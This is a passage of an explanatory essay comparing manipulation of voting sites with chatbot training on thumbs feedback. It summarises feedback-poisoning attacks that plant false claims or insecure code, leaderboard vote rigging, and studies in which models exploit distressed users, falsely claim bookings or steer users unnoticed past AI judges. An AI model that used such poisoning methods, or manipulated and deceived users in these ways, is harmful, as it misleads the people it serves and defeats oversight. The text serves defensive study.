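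If that happened with thumbs feedback, it would make the targeting problem worse. The therapy model only had to learn from examples that certain clues went with certain ratings. A model that had learned a concept of what raters reward might infer how to please a new kind of user without having trained on any.

### What released assistants do

The closest evidence from a deployed product is the study of Claude's conversations by Sharma and colleagues. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That's well below 2 per cent, the smallest share for which Williams and colleagues report results, but it would be many people on a popular service. Conversations with signs of vulnerability generally carried a greater risk of distorting the user's beliefs or choices. Riskier conversations also received more thumbs-ups than average.

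These findings are consistent with thumbs having taught Claude to exploit vulnerable people, but we'd expect them even if that hadn't happened, because people in distress ask for different things and may rely on the answers more. The study didn't examine how training on thumbs had affected Claude. The flattering version of GPT-4o doesn't show whether thumbs can teach a model to target vulnerable people either, because it praised everybody. If it had flattered only a few lonely people, users might never have noticed.

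Models can already use a person's troubles against them when given a hidden goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play a company's assistant with a hidden sales goal and respond to scripted customers. One customer, who said money was extremely tight, asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

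Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever followed the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the use of such tactics rose by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said they were short of money than for those who said they weren't. The models used these tactics because of an instruction from the company, not training on ratings, so the study shows that most of them can do this but not whether training on thumbs feedback would teach them to.

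A company could find that out by comparing a model's answers before and after training on thumbs feedback, and checking whether they got worse for vulnerable users in particular. Outsiders can't easily do this because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the check needs conversations like those used in training.

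## Could a small group of users steer a model, as voters steered Digg?

Kongsilp's polite customers taught a model bad habits without meaning to. Other raters might try to change a model deliberately, as the Digg Patriots did with Digg's front page. Feedback poisoning means giving ratings in order to teach a model something false or harmful.

A Digg user could submit any link and then vote for it. Chatbot users can't write the answers they rate, so an attacker has to get the model to produce a false claim before upvoting it. This is an obstacle, but researchers have found ways round it. In tests on systems rebuilt in the laboratory, *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could abuse the feedback channel of code assistants.

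### Two hundred ratings in 2,000

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could do using only messages and thumbs ratings. Their attacker worded messages so that the model sometimes repeated a false claim, then rated those answers up and the accurate ones down. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset and used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

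One false claim described an animal that doesn't exist. Before the attack, the model preferred the false description to the correct answer in 5 per cent of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 per cent with one version of the attack and 65 per cent with another. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the weaker version had removed the model's preference for the correct answer without giving it much of a preference for the false one.

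The attack worked better with false financial news. The model chose the false headlines 34 per cent of the time without malicious ratings, and the attack raised this to about 81 per cent. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a company that checked only overall ability would not have noticed the attack.

KTO partly protects against labels that strongly contradict the model, but this didn't help much here because the attacker's messages had already made the false answers fairly likely.

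Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of malicious and ordinary ratings. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share of the total. With 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time.

### Open questions are harder to poison

People don't usually ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as what the animal was, the model went back to its original answers. This held for the invented facts and the false news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

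Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded programs that switched off a routine check on whether a website is genuine. When only 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, 60 per cent of the programs the model wrote had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to strengthen something a model already does than to override facts it has learned. If they're right, an attacker would do better to promote a flaw the model already produces than an invented fact. The user might not notice the flaw, because the program still works.

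The researchers also wrote false answers themselves and put them straight into the training data. The invented facts then appeared in 93 per cent of open-ended answers, so this kind of training can plant a fact firmly. The ordinary attacker was limited by having to rely on answers that the model wrote in response to contrived messages.

The choice of training method can also make a large difference. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of separate thumbs ratings, the false claim turned up in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open-ended ones. The problem therefore isn't unique to KTO, but DPO's effect on the multiple-choice questions was far weaker, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

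The study did not test any company's own training process. The researchers used the same trick to get GPT-5 to write the false claim, but they could not retrain GPT-5 on the ratings. They also did not test training a reward model on thumbs, as Meta did with its hearts. The reward model would first have to learn to favour the false claim, and the assistant would then have to write the claim during training to be rewarded for it. That might weaken an attack, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

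### Why honest ratings don't cancel it

On a voting site, all posts compete for the same front page, so an honest vote for any other post counts against a rigged one. When a model is trained on thumbs, its answers don't compete this way, so a thumbs-up for a good pasta recipe does nothing to correct a false claim about an animal.

Each rating slightly changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. Malicious ratings that all favour one claim push the model the same way, so their effects add up. Honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions, which Hillel and colleagues think is probably why adding more of them didn't help.

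Suppose each of 100 malicious ratings moves the model 1 unit towards a false claim, while each of 10,000 unrelated ratings moves it 0.1 units, towards the claim or away from it at random. The malicious ratings add up to 100 units. The unrelated ones mostly cancel out, and their total is typically only about 10 units in one direction or the other (0.1 times the square root of 10,000). That is too little to undo the malicious ratings, even though the unrelated ones outnumber them 100 to one.

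In another invented example, a company collects a million honest ratings and a small group adds 200 malicious ones, all on one subject. Only honest ratings on that subject would reliably counteract the malicious ones, and if the subject is rare, there may be hardly any.

| Where the group aims its 200 ratings | Honest ratings on that subject | Malicious share of ratings on that subject |
|---|---|---|
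| A popular programming language | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| An obscure food supplement | 20 | 91% |

In both cases the group supplies only 0.02 per cent of the company's ratings. If the company collected twice as much honest feedback, 83 per cent of the ratings on the supplement would still be malicious. The company would need ten times as much honest feedback for honest ratings on the supplement to match the malicious ones.

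This resembles Digg's queue, where the Patriots could bury a story because only a handful of people had voted on it. A good story that got out of the queue then reached many more people, but a rare subject may never attract that many.

A small group could most easily capture the subjects that few people ask about. Digg's organised voters wanted the front page, which everyone saw, whereas a group that poisoned an assistant's answers about one supplement would reach only the people who asked about it. That could still be worth a lot to the company selling the supplement. To make an assistant more flattering to everyone, the group would have to outweigh honest ratings on almost every subject. The GPT-4o case showed that honest users may push an assistant that way anyway.

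The finding that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share also has limits. Hillel and colleagues trained on every rating in their mixture, but a company that trained on a random 1 per cent of its feedback would use only about two of the 200 malicious ratings. The study's largest mixtures contained around 10,000 ratings, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for millions.

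### No documented case

Hillel and colleagues report no case of people coordinating their thumbs feedback to steer a released assistant. Neither do OpenAI's and Meta's accounts of their own training on feedback. The threat has therefore been shown only in experiments so far, unlike vote manipulation on Digg, where buyers, sellers and leaked emails all came to light.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since thumbs ratings are private and a company might not recognise a failed attack. Attackers may also have little reason to try, because they can't easily tell whether their ratings had any effect. Marketers already publish misleading posts on Reddit for chatbots to find. The effect of those posts is easier to check, and they may well be a better use of an attacker's money.

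### Rigging the leaderboard

Crowds also rate AI models on Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes decide each model's place on a public leaderboard. Developers advertise their models' rankings and can use the results to choose which version to release, so the votes can influence which models people use.

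Gamblers also have a stake in Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* reports about $1.95 million in trading on two markets that use it to determine the top model for November 2026.

Arena doesn't simply count wins, because beating a strong model should earn more than beating a weak one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score R so that:

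chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes.

An attacker who wants to promote one model has to identify which anonymous answers came from that model. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), software can do this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and roughly a thousand votes could then alter the leaderboard if the site had no defences. But each model appears in only about 1 per cent of contests, so the attacker would have to go through many more than a thousand contests to cast those votes.

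*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. A model's score depends on how strong its opponents seem, so a vote on any pair can slightly shift other models' scores. An attacker can therefore use every contest, for example by voting against the model ranked one place above the favoured one. The researchers simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard.

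They report that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Most of their tests used 20,000 rigged votes, slightly more than 1 per cent of the votes in the data. Under ideal conditions, these moved a model up about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in contests that included that model. At the prices uSocial once charged for Digg votes, 20,000 would cost $16,000 to $20,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

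However, a model typically rose from around 92nd place to 82nd, which would lead few people to choose it. Many models low in the table have similar scores, so a small change can move one several places. In a smaller test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the models' identities and could see only the public scores. The average gain there was three places.

Honest votes didn't offer much protection here either. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 votes from other users, the model boosted by rigged votes lost only about one place. The honest voters were mostly repeating earlier voters' opinions, not trying to correct that model's score, while every rigged vote pushed in the same direction.

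### Catching the riggers

Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Suspending people who keep giving the same response.** This removed about 80 per cent of the gain from one simple kind of rigging, but an attacker can get round it by varying the votes.
- **Looking for people who vote unlike everyone else.** This caught some attackers until they mixed in ordinary votes. Detection then fell to 20 per cent, while the attackers lost less than 15 per cent of their gain.
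- **Throwing out surprising results.** The researchers discarded a vote if the losing model had been expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time. The rigged model still gained six or seven places.

Discarding surprising results also distorts the ranking. A model that would win 70 per cent of its contests against a rival should lose the other 30 per cent. If a site discards those losses, the favourite looks unbeatable and voters find it harder to correct a score that is too high.

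The simulations leave out much of what protects the real site, which already limited how fast people could vote and used software to block bots. Min and colleagues told its operators about the problem in September 2024. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports work with the operators on further defences, and concludes that these made an attack substantially more expensive.

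Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In July 2025 the site tightened its filter on repeated requests, which removes around 10 per cent of votes. It also began filtering out more conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its name. In September it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, though the changelog doesn't give their number.

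When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the votes it removed had little effect, but the filters would have missed an attacker who looked like an ordinary voter.

### The best of 27

A developer can also gain an advantage when every vote is honest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million contests and found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4 in April 2025.

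Picking the highest of several scores makes a model look better than it is, because scores are partly luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site with two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

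LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was normal statistical noise. That's true, but a company exploits that noise when it enters many versions and publishes the best score.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points, but that figure depends heavily on how much they assumed the versions would differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, or a win rate of just under 52 per cent against an equally good model, and said this advantage would fade as new users voted.

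New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because voters really do prefer the model's answers. LMArena sees that as a benefit, since testing helps companies find their best models, but "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, for example, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 came second on the leaderboard with expressive answers full of emojis. Users soon noticed that the public version didn't write like that. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences.

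OpenAI ran a similar risk when it chose HH because that version had won an A/B test. In both cases, even if the voters were honest, the company would still end up with the version that pleased them most. The more versions a company tries, the more likely it is to find one that pleases people for the wrong reasons.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and thought only some companies knew private testing was possible. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part if the site had room. Neither side was neutral, since Cohere, which led the study, has models competing on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its reputation.

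Large developers also received more data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. They then trained a model with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mixture, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the test used 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge instead of human voters. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can train for this style of test, but weaker evidence of how many places it would gain on the leaderboard.

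### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Willison thought that hiding the rejected scores encouraged companies to game the system and kept useful information from the public.

Arena adopted a milder remedy. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also shows a range of possible ranks beside each position, so readers can see when a lead might be due to chance.

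Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them. A company that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the released one, and Arena removes the score if they differ. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, and the new votes correct for scores that were high by luck. But a company can still test 27 versions and release the one that voters find most charming.

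In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes and also counts what users do, such as downloading a file the agent made or asking it to try again. Arena has had to revise the leaderboard's measures too. One gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September.

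## Which of the sites' defences carry over to training on thumbs?

Arena can remove a suspicious vote and recalculate its leaderboard. Once a company has trained a model on a thumbs-up, it can't simply remove the rating, which remains only as tiny changes to the numbers inside the model. To undo those changes, the company has to go back to an earlier version or train again. Defences for thumbs feedback therefore have to work mainly before or during training.

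Some of the sites' defences don't carry over to private chats. Hiding earlier votes is unnecessary, because thumbs are already private. SumUp traced votes along links of trust between users, but people who talk to a chatbot alone have no such links. Slashdot's users could check each other's votes because everyone could read the comments, but few people would want strangers reading their chats.

Rationing would be easier to copy. If a company trained on at most five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. Honest users would lose little, since most of them rarely rate. Nie and colleagues set a related limit at Meta, capping each AI character at 3 per cent of the selected conversations. They also removed near-identical prompts, which might remove some of an attacker's repeated messages. But they did this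 to get varied data, not to test a defence against cheats, so rationing thumbs remains only a proposal.

### Which raters to trust

A voting site can use someone's past votes to decide whether to trust the next one. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tried this for people who teach software whether chat messages are safe or offensive. In their main test, half the users were "helpers" who labelled messages correctly, and the other half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. Each user supplied about ten messages.

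The most successful method trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. If a user disagreed with the predictions too often, the method dropped all of that user's data. For everyone else, it dropped only the labels that contradicted the predictions.

| Method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 31% | 21% |
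| Judge each label separately | 19% | 31% |
| Judge both users and labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

The gaslight trolls sent only offensive messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. The data had no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the software had little to check the trolls' labels against. Both filters did worse than no filter. A group that rated only answers about one obscure food supplement might be just as hard to catch.

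Ju and colleagues also examined 527 messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Software identified rude or useless messages more accurately when it used everything a person had written. The test did not cover dishonest ratings, so it supports filtering thumbs only indirectly.

Ten labels per person is also far more than most chatbot users provide. Voting sites can compare people who voted on the same post, but a private answer normally has only one possible rater. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that companies can test paid annotators with questions whose answers they already know, but can't test ordinary users this way because users choose their own questions.

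Cai and Li's solution uses the occasions when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better. They would take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. A careful reader should choose the stronger model more often than someone who taps at random:

chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. In one of the paper's settings, μ is 0.74. Out of 50 choices, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model 37 times on average, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it about 27 times. Either count typically varies by three or four by chance, so 50 choices are usually enough to tell these users apart. After five choices the averages are 3.7 and 2.7, and the less attentive user could easily have the higher count by chance.

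Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, and discarded the 20% who seemed least attentive. The model trained on the remaining users' choices beat the starting model 1 to 6 percentage points more often than one trained on everyone's. The gain disappeared when both answers in a choice came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

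The filter's benefit was measured only against carelessness. The simulated users either judged well or tapped at random, and none tried to deceive the company. A careful user who loves flattery would easily pass the filter if the stronger model was also the more flattering one.

A company could instead trust people according to how often they turn out to be right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation app whose users report on traffic. The app trains a language model on a weighted average of their reports. Road sensors later show who was right, and the app adjusts each person's weight.

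Hao and Duan prove that under their rules, users do best by reporting honestly. The app loses some performance because it doesn't know from the start whom to trust, but the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was after 100.

The method depends on learning the truth afterwards, which Hao and Duan acknowledge isn't possible for crowdsourcing in general. An assistant's company could check whether a program runs or a booking exists, but it has no such test for advice about a marriage.

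### Making lies useless

If a company can't identify dishonest raters, it might combine ratings using a strategyproof rule, under which raters gain nothing by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different tastes are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, two raters each care about a different quality of an answer, say only humour for the first and only sources for the second.

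| | Humour | Sources | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Answer B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, the system chooses answer A because it has the higher total. But the first rater can pretend to dislike sources as much as they like humour. Answer A then appears to be worth nothing to that rater, so its total falls to ½ and the system chooses B. The first rater gains ¼ from the lie and the second loses ½.

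Using the median (the middle value when the reports are put in order) makes this kind of exaggeration much less useful, but it can produce a worse answer when everyone is honest. Suppose five people say how much they'd value an allergy warning in a recipe. Three find it slightly annoying (−1 each), and two have allergies and badly want it (+5 each).

| Reports | Sum | Decision by sum | Median | Decision by median |
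|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: −1, −1, −1, 5, 5 | 7 | Include | −1 | Leave out |
| One exaggerates: −10, −1, −1, 5, 5 | −2 | Leave out | −1 | Leave out |

The sum gives the better result when everyone is honest, but one person can reverse that result by exaggerating. That person can't move the median, but the median leaves out the warning even when everyone is honest, because it ignores how much the warning matters to the other two people.

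Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. With k raters, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose only between two fixed options. With 100 raters, following one person's preferences could mean picking an answer that only that person likes when another answer would have pleased all 100 almost as much. This is the worst case, and people with similar tastes would lose much less.

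The paper's compromise estimates each rater's tastes separately, takes the median across raters for each quality of an answer, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under some assumptions about the raters and the possible answers, nobody can gain much by lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. However, part of the possible error grows with the number of raters, so under the paper's guarantee, twice as many raters would each need to give about four times as many ratings to keep that part from growing. That is feasible for a small paid panel but not for millions of people who rarely use the thumbs.

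A median also offers little protection from someone with enough accounts to control the middle value. In Hao and Duan's traffic example, it never comes to rely on the most accurate person, so its losses grow in proportion to time.

Raters can still exaggerate somewhat with thumbs, even though each rating is only up or down. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that raters can manipulate standard training on comparisons by overstating how strongly they prefer something. For instance, a person who prefers blunt answers six times out of ten could choose them every time.

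Strategyproof training is still a proposal supported by proofs, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic feedback and poisoning among the field's unsolved problems. The paper argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a system combines their ratings. Most chatbot users don't know what happens to their thumbs ratings, which probably keeps many of them rating honestly for now.

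### Approval from both sides

Community Notes shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), from X and several universities, propose using the same principle to train AI models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft. The site's bridging formula would turn those predictions into a quality score, which would serve as the reward. Human raters would still decide which notes appeared.

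Li and colleagues also foresaw ways to game this reward. A model might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes that both sides like, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding some variety.

X began letting AI models propose notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, which uses several models, including a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026 the system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that reached helpful status, while using 22 per cent of people's ratings. It produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all the other writers combined.

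The totals are impressive, but the system also looks for posts that are likely to get a helpful note, screens its drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly, so the totals don't show how much the extra training contributed. They also count raters' approval, which is what the system is designed to win, so they can't rule out helpfulness hacking.

A field test of another AI writer had less striking results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13 per cent of the AI's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of human notes. The AI tended to submit its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings and were less likely to appear. The AI still had a higher success rate than about 85 per cent of individual human writers.

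A note needs about ten ratings before it can reach helpful status, whoever writes it. On X, 54 per cent of notes without a verdict had fewer than that. A private answer usually gets at most one rating, so the bridging formula cannot separate its quality from its viewpoint. Each new answer adds one known number, the rating, and two unknown ones, the answer's quality and its viewpoint. If a left-leaning user gives a thumbs-up, the answer may be good or may just lean left, and both explanations fit the rating perfectly.

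Predicting the missing ratings doesn't remove this problem, because a model needs data on how different people rate the same answer. A company could get that data by having a varied panel rate a shared set of answers, but it would then be relying on annotators again, and the thumbs would play only a minor role.

Bridging might therefore help to train assistants that write for the public, as AI note writers do on X. It could also use more than raters' approval there, because raters can suggest changes to an AI's note in the live system studied in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). But bridging can't work directly on thumbs from private chats.

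### Waiting for the consequences

A thumbs-up usually comes before the user knows how things turned out. YouTube had a similar problem with clicks and began asking people about videos after they had watched them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation).

In one of their settings, an assistant advises customers in an online shop. A customer may be delighted to hear that a television has a feature they need, then discover after buying it that it doesn't. In ordinary training, the rater judges the advice straight after it is given. In hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens next, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the advice.

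The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to make false or vague claims, which made the simulated customers happier with its advice but served their real needs worse. Training on hindsight ratings served those needs better, and the assistant trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

This measurably helps with one of the main weaknesses of thumbs, but most of the evidence comes from simulated customers, and the outcomes were simple. Software can easily predict how someone will feel about a television that lacks the feature they wanted. Predicting what happens after someone confronts their sister would be much harder, and a wrong prediction could teach the assistant to give bad advice.

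### Turning the signal down

A company can also give thumbs less influence. In Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta, a low weight on hearts avoided most of the loss in helpfulness caused by a higher weight, but it didn't get rid of the needless goodbyes. This is some of the best evidence for any of these defences because it comes from real users, though of only one product.

Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups only to help pick training examples. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit the predictor's mistakes than reinforcement learning does, because the predictions only help choose among answers that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing in whatever direction the predictor rewards.

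They also protected their main reward model by filtering out some pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that it wouldn't score answers on these features instead of quality. They compared each new version of the assistant with the old one using two reward models, only one of which had guided reinforcement learning. The other was harder to game because the assistant hadn't been trained against it.

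It's hard to know how far a model can be trained against a reward model before the reward model stops being reliable. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to find out during training. In one experiment, they trained a small model to write short stories, using grades from a model of similar ability. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert and checked some of the stories.

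The expert's scores rose at first and then fell as training continued. At their peak, they had gained only 8 per cent of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores could achieve. In a second experiment, where a stronger model planned research, the figure was 39 per cent.

Ye and Benton then kept collecting new feedback from the expert and retraining the grader on it as the model changed. This achieved about 80 per cent of the possible improvement for the stories, with as little as a twentieth of the expert's gradings, and all of it for the research plans, with a tenth.

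The turning point varied from run to run, and the damage was hard to reverse once training had passed it. A fixed limit, like the one Meta set on win rates, might therefore stop one run too early and another too late. In some of their experiments, Ye and Benton instead checked about 100 answers at regular intervals and stopped training when the expert's scores fell. A company could use a small panel of careful raters in the same way, even if thumbs supplied most of its data.

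In the same experiments, graders trained on the expert's full written comments were much harder to exploit than those trained only on its scores. This is less encouraging for thumbs, which contain even less information than scores. The experiments involved no real users, so they support stopping early and refreshing the reward model in general, but not a particular way of using thumbs.

Companies can also use thumbs to monitor a model without training on them. A sudden fall in ratings may reveal a fault, and a sudden rise is a reason to read some of the answers before treating it as an improvement. Because the model isn't trained on these ratings, training doesn't directly push it to raise or lower them. This protection disappears if the company releases whichever version scores best, as OpenAI did with HH.

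OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. That would help with an assistant that flatters everyone, but OpenAI can block only the problems its tests detect. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit vulnerable users often passed public tests for sycophancy. Adding standard safety examples, even as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the therapy model's harmful advice but improved its test scores, which made the problem harder to detect.

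### When another model checks the ratings

Reddit now uses language models to look for manipulation, and a company could use one to check conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested four versions:

- The judge removed any conversation in which it thought the assistant had behaved harmfully.
- The judge did the same but followed a written set of principles.
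- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2.
- The researchers kept the conversations that the judge rejected and used them as examples of what not to do.

These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting. In the bookings setting, where the software always failed, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made a booking. The model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

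A filter can increase the share of rewarded examples that contain subtle manipulation. Suppose users reward 100 conversations. The assistant lies about the booking in 80, steers the user away from booking in 15 and admits the failure in five. The filter removes all 80 lies but only five of the conversations with steering. That leaves ten that steer and five that are honest, so steering has risen from 15 per cent of the rewarded examples to 67 per cent.

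In the therapy setting, the conversations that the judge let through were much less harmful than average, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits, apparently from the borderline cases. Removing the worst examples didn't remove the incentive, because users kept rewarding answers that leaned towards encouraging those habits.

A current model would probably notice more of the steering than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but a current assistant would probably also be better at steering without being noticed. A judge that sees only what users write, like Kongsilp's, can't catch failures the users haven't noticed. To catch those, a company would do better to check the booking or the database directly.

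### Failure by failure

| Failure on the voting sites | Counterpart in assistants | Defence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vote without reading | Users tap without reading | Dropping inattentive raters | Measured benefit of 1 to 6 points, with simulated users and 50 choices each |
| Organised groups vote dishonestly | Users give false ratings on purpose | Filtering by each rater's history | Mixed: error fell from 31% to 12% with crude trolls but rose with gaslight trolls |
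| One person votes from many accounts | One person rates from many accounts | Limits on ratings per account | Proposed only |
| One person votes from many accounts | One person rates from many accounts | SumUp's links of trust | Not applicable: users have no links |
| Users vote tactically | Raters exaggerate to steer a model | Medians and other strategyproof rules | Proposed only: proofs, with a cost in accuracy |
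| One side outvotes the other | The largest group's views dominate | Bridging | Mixed for public notes; not applicable to answers with one rater |
| Voters follow earlier votes | No close counterpart | Hidden scores | Not applicable: thumbs are already private |
| People click on videos that disappoint them | Users approve of advice that turns out badly | Rating after a simulated outcome | Measured benefit, mostly with simulated customers |
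| Content that is quick to like takes over | Flattery and needless goodbyes spread | A low weight on thumbs | Measured benefit with real users, in one product |
| Producers adapt to the ranking | Models exploit the reward model | Stopping early and collecting new expert ratings | Measured benefit, with a model as the expert |
| A bad redesign reaches everyone | A flattering update reaches everyone | Behaviour tests that can block a launch | Mixed: public tests missed models that targeted vulnerable users |
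| Spam wins votes | Manipulative answers win thumbs-ups | Filtering by AI judges | Mixed: less open lying, but more subtle steering in one setting |
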